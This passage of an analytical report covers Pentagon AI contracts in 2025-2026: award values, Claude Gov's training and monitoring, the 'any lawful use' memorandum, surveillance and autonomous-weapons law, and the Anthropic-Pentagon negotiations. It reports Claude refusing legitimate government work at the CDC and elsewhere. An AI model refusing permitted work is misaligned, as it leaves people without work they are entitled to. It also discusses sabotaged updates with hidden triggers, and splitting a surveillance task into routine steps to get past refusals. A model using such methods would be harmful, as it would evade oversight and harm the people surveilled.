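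The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply to Warren. In March 2026, after the Pentagon had agreed to let Grok into classified systems, Warren wrote to Hegseth again. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) refers to the September letter but mentions no answer. If Hegseth answered that letter privately, his answer evidently did not settle the matter. In the new letter, Warren asked for a copy of the Grok agreement and all communications about it.

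### What the awards were worth

An award of $200 million over two years averages at most $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, just after the award, and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, as cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The table compares the award with those figures under three assumptions about how much the Pentagon spends and how fast.

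| Assumption | Per quarter | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ceiling, spent in one year | $50 million | 3.6% | 0.29% |
| Whole ceiling, spread over two years | $25 million | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Only the $2 million committed at signing, over two years | $0.25 million | 0.018% | 0.0015% |

Even on the most generous assumption, the award was a small part of Anthropic's business in 2025 and a negligible part a year later. Judging by OpenAI's record, the last row is the most realistic. Anthropic took in $2 million about every 16 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

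OpenAI was larger in 2025, so the award mattered even less to it. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million was two per cent of OpenAI's claimed annual revenue of $10 billion. With the award extended to two years, the annual share is at most one per cent.

The committed sum is small even as payment for the work. Assuming an engineer with a security clearance costs a company $500,000 a year, a reasonable figure, $2 million pays for two engineers for two years and leaves nothing for computing. A company that assigned a serious team would have paid for much of the work itself.

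Cancelling this agreement would have cost Anthropic very little, so in the later dispute the threat of cancellation alone could hardly have persuaded it to drop a restriction. To put real pressure on the company, the government had to threaten its other business, as it did in February 2026.

### What the companies gained besides money

Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) suggested that a key reason for the companies' interest was the larger budget behind the awards, and noted that the Pentagon was asking Congress for billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems. Much of that money was for things the four companies do not make, such as drones that fly alongside fighter jets. But a company already working with the Pentagon, with a working prototype and no need to compete again, would be well placed for the rest.

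The awards also helped the companies sell to other government customers. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on the day of its award, and brought its existing work with NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories under that name. xAI announced its Pentagon contract and its place in the GSA catalogue in the same post. The Pentagon was a useful reference for a two-year-old company that had just apologised for its chatbot's antisemitism. Anthropic had less need of such a reference, because the government had already cleared Claude in June 2025 for sensitive but unclassified work. In August, Anthropic agreed with GSA to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The July award may have helped with that agreement, but Anthropic was selling to agencies well before the award.

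A company could also learn things from the Pentagon that it could not learn elsewhere. Engineers who watch a logistics officer use an agent find out where it fails, for instance when two depots record the same part under different numbers. CDAO said one aim of the awards was to help the companies understand national-security needs. Anthropic expected performance data and feedback from operations. The public notices do not include the data terms that determine how much of that knowledge a company may use in its commercial models, an issue that was also part of Warren's worry about xAI.

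### What the Pentagon gained from four suppliers

The Pentagon committed about $8 million and got to try four companies' models and engineers at once. It had reason to compare them. Task Force Lima, a CDAO study group, had spent almost 18 months assessing generative AI and effectively approved it in December 2024, subject to technical guardrails and precautions. Breaking Defense reported that the Marine Corps was still telling its people to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". An office with several models can give each one the same hundred equipment orders and count the wrong entries, or ask each for work that the military considers legitimate and count the refusals.

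The companies' offerings also differed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* noted that the Pentagon would get cloud infrastructure as well as language models and agents. OpenAI offered government customers advance notice of what it was developing so they could plan for it. If one company fell behind, went out of business or raised its prices, the Pentagon would already have contracts with the other three.

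Having alternatives also gave the Pentagon more leverage over any developer that refused to allow a particular use. According to an account that the district court found undisputed, Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over the department.

In July 2025 that threat would have been weaker. Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir, while xAI could only promise that its models would soon be available there. The Pentagon could not move a classified task to Grok just because it had signed a contract with xAI. Fine-tuning Claude on the Pentagon's data would make switching harder still, because that training does not transfer to Gemini or GPT. An office that had spent a year building its workflow around one model would have to rebuild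 and retest much of it.

A customer with four suppliers has no leverage over a restriction that all four share. If every developer had refused to let its models select and attack targets without human control, the Pentagon could not have taken that work elsewhere. But Google and xAI had not mentioned any forbidden uses when they announced their awards, and OpenAI's limits depended on how it interpreted its own policy. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to expect that if Anthropic refused a lawful use, at least one of the others would accept it.

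## The models made for government users

A product sold "for government" may be a model trained differently from the public one, or only the public model on a more secure server. Different training can change which requests the model refuses, while a secure server changes who can read the requests and who can switch the model off. Anthropic's Claude Gov differs from the public Claude in both respects. Because of the lawsuits of 2026, outsiders know more about it than about any rival product.

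### Security authorisations

A federal agency may not put sensitive data into a cloud service until the service has passed a security review. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, lets agencies reuse one another's reviews. Its strictest level, High, is for unclassified data whose exposure or loss could do severe harm. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

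In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these as the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified data. An Army officer could then use Claude to enter an equipment order, as long as the order and the depot records were unclassified. If the records were secret, the officer would need a model on a classified network, though it could be the same model.

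These reviews cover how a service stores data and who can access it, but not whether the model will do what an officer asks. A model can therefore have every authorisation and still refuse a request.

Claude Gov was already running on classified networks by then. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said it can operate in top secret environments. In its March 2026 complaint against the Pentagon, Anthropic wrote that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Microsoft had put GPT-4 into a Top Secret cloud in May 2024, so the claim is true only if the Pentagon was not using GPT-4 or if GPT-4 no longer counted as a frontier model.

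The product names are confusing. Anthropic announced Claude Gov as a model only for customers in classified environments. Two months later, according to the district court, it agreed with GSA to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government, where most people do not work in such environments. The court may have used the name loosely, since it also wrote in the same order that the Department of Veterans Affairs had "Claude for Government" and the Department of Health and Human Services had an enterprise version of Claude. Those departments probably had something close to the public model in a secure setting.

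### How Claude Gov differs from the public Claude

*Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary that sides with the company, summarises a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. According to that summary, Anthropic employees with security clearances first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet, one of the company's general-purpose models, for classified work. Anthropic later developed Claude Gov on its own initiative and at its own expense.

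Anthropic's Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", according to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). A public chatbot has some reason to refuse such material, since the user may have leaked it, but intelligence analysts work with it every day. Anthropic also said that the models were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages and dialects that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. It suggested using them for work including threat assessment, strategic planning and operational support.

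Anthropic gave no refusal rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference is. It said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The standard for passing may still have differed, because a model built to discuss classified documents should answer some test prompts that the public model should refuse.

Even less is public about the refusals that Anthropic kept in Claude Gov. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The company also trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles about weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting values such as privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might well refuse to turn phone records into a list of protesters.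 But the district court found only that some of the public model's protections also exist on Claude Gov, and it is unclear how much of this training the two models share.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anthropic's standard training | Fewer refusals on classified material; other differences not public |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
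| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but always the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The model's training may not match the usage policy. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed some intelligence collection, as well as offensive cyber operations. An officer was therefore allowed to request a tool to break into an enemy network, but the model could still refuse to write it if Anthropic had not also changed the training. The model may also do what the two restrictions forbid. The policy bans mass surveillance of Americans, yet the model may produce the list of protesters if the analyst breaks the job into routine enough steps.

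If it does, the monitor may give some of those prompts a high risk score. The district court did not specify who reads the scores. A supervisor at the agency or at the contractor running the system might notice the pattern and stop the analyst. The customer would then be enforcing the developer's rule against its own staff, and it could just as easily choose not to review the scores.

### How the Pentagon gets a new version

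Anthropic delivers each model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. Ramasamy compared the model to a cake in a restaurant: once the waiter has served it, the chef cannot reach into the dining room to change the recipe, and must bake another cake even if the first lacks only a teaspoon of baking soda.

Before a new version goes into use, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to questions and requests that result. The old version stays in service until the customer confirms that the new one performs as expected.

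This arrangement suits a military that does not want a supplier changing its tools suddenly. It also means the Pentagon cannot quickly remove a refusal it dislikes, though staff can reword the prompt or switch to another model.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The best-documented case of Claude refusing government work occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 and did not involve Claude Gov or the military. The district court's account does not identify the prompts that the commercial Claude refused, but Anthropic's precautions against biological weapons are a likely cause. An epidemiologist may need to know why one strain of a virus spreads faster than another, and someone trying to build a weapon might ask the same question. The model cannot check who is asking, so if it always refuses the question, it will stop both of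 them.

It is unclear whether the refusals came from the model's training or from the separate safeguards on the commercial version, which can also block requests. The cause affects the fix, because a developer can loosen separate safeguards for one customer without changing the model, whereas a trained refusal may require a new version of the model. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reports that the CDC ended up with access to a version with fewer guardrails, which fits either explanation.

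Anthropic's Ramasamy said the company worked "promptly" with its partners and the government once it learned of the problem. But during the contract negotiations that began in December 2025, Anthropic was still telling the Pentagon that the issue was "almost resolved", so the fix may have taken weeks or longer.

Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust Claude. The district court saw no evidence that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them. Ramasamy also said that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions. The CDC was not the only agency whose requests Claude refused. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more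 than one occasion".

Claude Gov removes one possible cause of such trouble, because its monitor cannot block a prompt. Any refusal has to come from the model itself or from software that the Pentagon or its contractors have added. The CDC incident is still relevant to the Pentagon, because an epidemiologist who gets a refusal can look up the answer elsewhere and wait for a repair, while a crew identifying incoming drones has only seconds to act.

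### What OpenAI, xAI and Google offer

FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* described the launch of Claude Gov as speeding up a "public sector AI race". In 2025, the other three developers mostly offered government users their public models in a secure setting.

**OpenAI** has offered both kinds of product. ChatGPT Gov, introduced in January 2025, uses the public model and is much the same as the version of ChatGPT sold to businesses. An agency runs it in its own part of Microsoft's cloud, which gives the agency more control over its data. When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government that June, it also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis". The contract document whose wording OpenAI disputes refers to "OpenAI Mission Models", which appear to be custom models of this kind. How the custom models' training differs from ChatGPT's does not appear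 to be public.

The bigger difference from Claude Gov is that OpenAI says it controls the safeguards itself. If so, OpenAI can still block a request after the Pentagon starts using the model, which Anthropic cannot do.

**xAI** used the name Grok for Government for a whole sales programme. According to Axios, the company said it would bring "all of our world-class AI tools" to federal, state and local governments and to national-security customers. A local government that bought a Grok for Government product would presumably get the same Grok as everyone else. xAI also offered custom models for national security, which would be made specifically for government, but in July 2025 it did not explain how it would train them.

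**Google** launched Gemini for Government in August 2025 through an agreement with GSA. It packages existing products, including Gemini models and tools for building agents, in a cloud with FedRAMP High authorisation. Google promoted its price and security and did not present it as a retrained model, so it is best understood as the public Gemini in a secure setting. It later became the first model on GenAI.mil.

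A developer can lose control over how its model is used in a secure setting, even when the model is unchanged. If an agency used Gemini on the offline version of Google's cloud and did not share its records, Google would know as little about the agency's prompts as Anthropic knows about the Pentagon's. Google also could not remotely stop a use it had forbidden.

### What a developer can still refuse after delivery

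Once the Pentagon has installed a copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic can no longer withhold it. Anthropic may have a right to end the contract, but the model would keep running until someone at the Pentagon or its contractor removed it. The contract still forbids the two restricted uses, though Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from the customer, a leak or the news. While the analyst is using the model, Anthropic can influence what it refuses only through the training it did beforehand.

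The Pentagon's stated worry also shifted from real-time interference to updates. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March, Michael told the district court that such interference was reasonably likely. A week later, in a second declaration, he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that the true concern was a "poisoned" new version that Anthropic might deliver, not real-time access.

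The evidence about Claude Gov shows that the first worry is unfounded, and so is most of the worry Michael called "drift", that the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. An installed model does not take in new training data. It will become dated, because it has no information about weapons that appeared after its training, but so will any supplier's model.

A poisoned update is harder to rule out. The Pentagon tests every new version, and the district court pointed out that the government had not explained why this testing would fail. But testing can miss rare faults. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate prompt in 10,000, at random, evaluators who try 1,000 prompts have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no refusals, while a workforce that enters a million prompts will see about a hundred. Deliberate sabotage could be even harder to find, because a saboteur would choose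 a trigger that evaluators were unlikely to try.

But this applies to every developer. The government conceded in the district court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its particular objection to Anthropic was a lack of trust. The district court rejected that argument in August 2026, and the appeals court largely accepted it in September.

The Pentagon's worry applies even without sabotage, because Anthropic openly trains Claude to act on certain values, and a model can apply them in situations that neither the developer nor the evaluators foresaw. At a May 2026 hearing, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even setting aside the fear of a "kill switch", the Pentagon would still have a model it could not predict. The refusals at the CDC show that this is more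 than a theoretical possibility, but they are a milder form of the problem because a refusal is visible. If an agent silently assigns a shipment of shells to the wrong depot, the officer may not find out until the shells fail to arrive.

The Pentagon can reduce the risk without asking a developer to drop its values. It can test its hardest cases on the exact copy of the model it will use, and keep a second model ready for urgent work. This testing is more useful if the supplier cannot change the copy, because soldiers will then get the same model that passed. These steps do not guarantee that Claude will answer in an emergency, but the Pentagon has no such guarantee for GPT, Gemini or Grok either.

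Anthropic regains some influence when the Pentagon wants a newer model, because it can decline to supply one, train it differently or ask for new terms. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The Pentagon can instead keep the old version or buy from another company, but models improve so fast that keeping an old one soon puts the Pentagon at a disadvantage.

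If OpenAI really does control the safeguards on its cloud, it could block a Pentagon request during an operation without releasing a new version of its model. Michael's original fear of interference in the middle of a battle therefore applies more to this arrangement than to Claude Gov.

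## From pilot projects to "any lawful use", August 2025 to January 2026

The July 2025 awards paid for prototypes and committed about $2 million to each company. Six months later, federal agencies could get all four companies' models for a dollar or less, the Pentagon had put Gemini on its staff's desktops, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

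### A dollar per agency

The civilian side of government acted first. On 5 August the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule, the supplier catalogue that xAI had already joined. It then agreed a nominal price with each developer.

| Developer | Announced in 2025 | Product | Price per agency | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year |
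| Anthropic | 12 August | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | Up to one year |
| Google | 21 August | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
| xAI | 25 September | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | 18 months |

At these prices the companies were in effect paying for users. If a hundred agencies had signed up for Claude, Anthropic would have earned $100, and GSA also expected the company to provide technical support. GSA said that OpenAI's offer included 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, and that Google's 47-cent offer included search, video generation and tools for building agents. GSA also got xAI to assign engineers to help agencies. An agency that had rebuilt its routines around a model by the time the offer ended would probably pay a more ordinary price to keep it.

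Anthropic's agreement did not include Claude Gov, although the district court later wrote that it did. GSA described Claude for Government as suitable for sensitive unclassified work.

None of the four announcements warned agencies that a developer might forbid some of their work.

### The September dispute over surveillance

By mid-September two senior administration officials were complaining about this. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, reported the account they gave on condition of anonymity. Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. Its policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. Some contractors had no alternative, because in some cases Claude was the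 only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, based on its politics. Albergotti gave no example of the company allowing one agency what it had refused another, and Anthropic declined to comment. The officials' complaint about vague wording is better supported. Anthropic prohibited domestic surveillance without defining it for law enforcement, so a contractor could not tell in advance whether searching a named suspect's public posts would count, for example.

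OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Albergotti read this as allowing legally authorised monitoring. On that reading, OpenAI's rule added almost nothing to the law, and an agency with legal authority for its surveillance had no reason to negotiate.

Albergotti also compared Claude with ordinary software such as Excel, which an agency can buy without worrying about whether it will be used to count weapons or pencils. Agencies were used to this. But Claude, unlike Excel, can read a suspect's posts and write a profile of the author, and a supplier has more reason to care how its product is used when the product does that part of the work.

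### GenAI.mil and the first demand

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) describes Gemini for Government as the first of several frontier models on the site. Google Cloud (2025) said three million civilian and military staff could use the platform. The site's tools were authorised at Impact Level 5, so staff could use them for sensitive but unclassified work.

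Grant, in *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*, expected Grok to be next, in early 2026, under a deal announced on 24 December. Hegseth then announced wider plans for Grok at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe these plans as covering both classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon also contracted for OpenAI's ChatGPT. In June 2026 it began moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for its own policies, to GenAI.mil, which CDAO (2026) calls the department's official AI platform.

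The launch announcement did not mention Google's July award, a $2 million prototype agreement, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon bought the licences under that agreement or a separate one. Five months after the award, Google was supplying the whole department.

Claude was not on the site, although the military already used it on classified networks. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic had begun to discuss adding it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic at that point that it must remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This is the earliest such demand in the court's account. Over the following months, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

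The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) repeats a different explanation, taken from news reports. According to those reports, Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials, worried that the company might object to some uses, demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The paper also mentions reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If Anthropic asked about that operation, the question came too late to have caused the demand, though it may have hardened the Pentagon's position.

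A simpler explanation is the plan for a single website, GenAI.mil, where a lieutenant would choose between several models from a menu. Claude had reached the military through platforms such as Palantir's, whose operators had accepted Anthropic's usage policy. If each model on the site came with its own list of forbidden uses, the lieutenant would have to know both which model could lawfully do the job and which supplier allowed it. Any large organisation would want one set of rules for such a site, though no official appears to have given this as the reason.

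### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth turned the demand into general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy. It was one of three issued the same day, and he followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. He did not specify whether existing contracts had to change or whether the order covered other transaction agreements, the instrument used for the July 2025 awards.

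Hegseth's immediate reason was that the Pentagon needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the rest of the memorandum, he argued more broadly that military AI was a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. He wanted officials to weigh such risks as if the country were at war. On this view, a supplier's usage policy is another source of delay, like a slow security review.

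In the same paragraph as the order on contracts, Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Tuning needs a different remedy from usage policies, because a contract clause can cancel a policy but does not retrain the model. To address tuning, Hegseth ordered CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days.

He also wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. That would make the Pentagon more dependent on frequent deliveries from developers and leave it less time to test each model. Two months later, the Pentagon's lawyers warned about a sabotaged update from Anthropic.

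### What the term covers

An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's list of forbidden uses and leaves the law as the only limit. How strict that limit is depends on what counts as law. A statute clearly counts, but a Pentagon manual is harder to classify because the department can rewrite it, even though staff must follow it. If Congress repeals a restriction, or government lawyers interpret one more loosely, the Pentagon can do more with the model without asking the developer to amend the contract.

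### Bulk analysis of bought data

The most detailed account of the law on an analyst turning purchased phone records into a list of protesters comes from an interested party. In the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT, two civil-liberties groups, asked the appeals court to accept their brief supporting Anthropic. Much of the evidence they cite, however, comes from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

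The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before it demands certain records from a phone or internet company. It does not cover data brokers, who are free to sell such records to the government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of surveillance, but the Pentagon maintains that buying data is not one of them.

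The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches might reach further. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of cell-tower records showing where a person's phone had been. The analyst's records may reveal just as much. But the Defense Intelligence Agency reads *Carpenter* narrowly and says it does not address purchases, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that the seller can consent to the sale on its own. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they are right.

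The Pentagon's manual on intelligence work, issued in 2016, lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it. The manual's definition of "publicly available" includes anything sold to the public.

So the agency can probably buy the records, and has done so before. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database that staff could search with internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and trace where one of them had been. Another supplier, X-Mode, collected location data through ordinary apps, including a Muslim prayer app, and sold the data to military customers.

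The list of protesters is legally riskier than the purchase. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. An analyst might therefore need a better justification to ask for "everyone who attended the protests" than to ask for the home address behind every phone in the city, even though the second request would expose far more people.

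In practice the agency's lawyers and supervisors decide. A court can overrule them only if someone sues, and the people on the list are unlikely to know that it exists. The ACLU and CDT point out that the government regularly gets such cases dismissed by arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show anyone watched them, or that a trial would reveal state secrets. The government can also secretly interpret a statute very broadly. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that covered records "relevant" to foreign-intelligence investigations.

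A usage policy that bans mass surveillance of Americans would apply even if the agency's lawyers approved the work. A legal memo would not fix the breach, so the analyst's supervisor would have to ask Anthropic for an exception or use another tool. Other tools can already do part of the job. Locate X can follow a phone home, and ordinary database software can match the address to a property record. A language model helps most with unstructured material, such as posts. If a human analyst needs an hour to read one person's posts and records and write a page about them, profiling 50,000 people would take 25 years of full-time work. A model could do it in days, so the labor required would no longer protect most of those people from being profiled.

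Anthropic's restriction was also narrower than the civil-liberties groups would have liked. They cite a New York Times report that the company did not object to using Claude on information collected under FISA. That information can include Americans' messages to foreigners under surveillance. The government collects hundreds of millions of communications a year through the FISA programme for foreign targets.

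### A weapon that selects its own targets

The written procedure for autonomous weapons is much more specific than the rules on bought data. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone over a valley to find and destroy any missile launcher of a certain model. The drone is autonomous under the directive because people have chosen only a class of targets, not the individual launchers. If the commander instead designates the four launchers parked at a particular crossroads, the same drone is semi-autonomous, even if it flies there and homes in on them by itself.

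The drone in the valley needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the military fields it. They must check, among other things, that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it either stays within the time and area the commander intended or stops and requests instructions. The semi-autonomous drone doesn't need this review. Neither does a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles, if an operator supervises it and it targets objects rather than people.

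The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires them to permit "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a human to approve each target. A commander can exercise that judgement by studying the valley and deciding to launch. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version of the directive.

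The law of war applies in any case, so it would be unlawful to use a drone in a populated valley if the drone could not tell a launcher from a school bus. The Pentagon sets most of the other limits itself, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has not written the directive into law, but it does require the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days and, through 2029, to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

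Hegseth's memorandum could loosen these limits further. It ordered CDAO to align existing AI policy with the new strategy, and it set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive non-statutory requirements, which include the directive. Hegseth did not mention the directive, though, and it is unclear whether the board could bypass the directive's own rules on waivers.

Some of the officials who approve weapons also have a stake in the contract dispute. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, was under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve a weapon's development. The under secretary told to write the "any lawful use" clause is one of the three who approve fielding. This is not improper, but officials judging whether a model is safe enough for a weapon would also be trying to remove its supplier's objections.

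Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would keep Claude out of the drone even if all the officials approved it. Amodei's stated reason is that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he says the weapons may prove critical to national defence. If he is right about reliability, Claude should fail the directive's tests anyway, and the ban would matter mainly if the Pentagon waived the tests, rushed them or missed a rare fault. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about Claude's faults but far less about the valley.

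The ban could also be hard to apply to borderline cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. A model that ranks 200 possible targets for an officer, who approves each in a few seconds, is part of a semi-autonomous system under the directive. Whether that counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" depends on the contract's definition. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

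### Elected authority and outdated law

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should decide such cases, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. Congress can also ban the purchase of location data or the fielding of a weapon. In February 2026, President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

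The companies' record partly supports this argument. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all loosened their rules on military work without asking the public. A company could tighten its rules just as freely, and an officer planning an operation would want to know that a lawful order could still be carried out next month.

Anthropic replied that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The age of the rules supports this claim, since the main statute on stored records is from 1986, and the Pentagon's manual and the *Carpenter* decision both predate models that can read a person's posts, purchases and movements together and write up the result. Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. If that happened, an agency could break its own rules by accident.

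This reply is much stronger for surveillance than for weapons. For weapons, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 with AI in mind, and named officials have to sign. For purchased data, an agency lawyer reading an old statute in private may end up making the decision that the Pentagon says belongs to elected authority. Congress has never voted to allow or forbid the military to profile Americans from purchased records, and by April 2026 it had passed no law on how the Pentagon may use AI models.

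## Anthropic's refusal and the government's response, December 2025 to March 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over "any lawful use" in the autumn of 2025. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, traded draft contract terms in emails that became public through Anthropic's lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the private talks "staid and respectful", but by February both sides were also arguing through the press.

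### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and by January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work allowed even offensive cyber operations. The company refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit says autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying an object as a military target, deciding that it meets the conditions for an attack, and launching the strike. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet do this reliably. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a mistake could kill American troops as well as civilians. On surveillance, Amodei mainly objected that a promise to stay within the law would not prevent domestic surveillance, because the law permits some of it.

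In an email of 15 January, Amodei presented the limits as technical advice. He wrote that they came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. But Anthropic also told the district court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A more reliable model could remove the technical objection but not the one based on values, so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that Anthropic would drop the limits once Claude improved.

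The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael's side of the exchange. In January, after weeks of silence, he wrote that he hoped for Anthropic's "revised POV". When Amodei repeated the two restrictions, Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that the Pentagon does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. This is a practical objection to any clause that allows only defensive uses, because a battery that shoots down missiles can often shoot down crewed aircraft too.

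On 15 February Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The disputed telephone call

Early in December, Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States and a Claude model that could help stop them. The answer outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). In a sworn declaration of 24 March, Michael told the district court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. The two accounts probably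 describe the same conversation.

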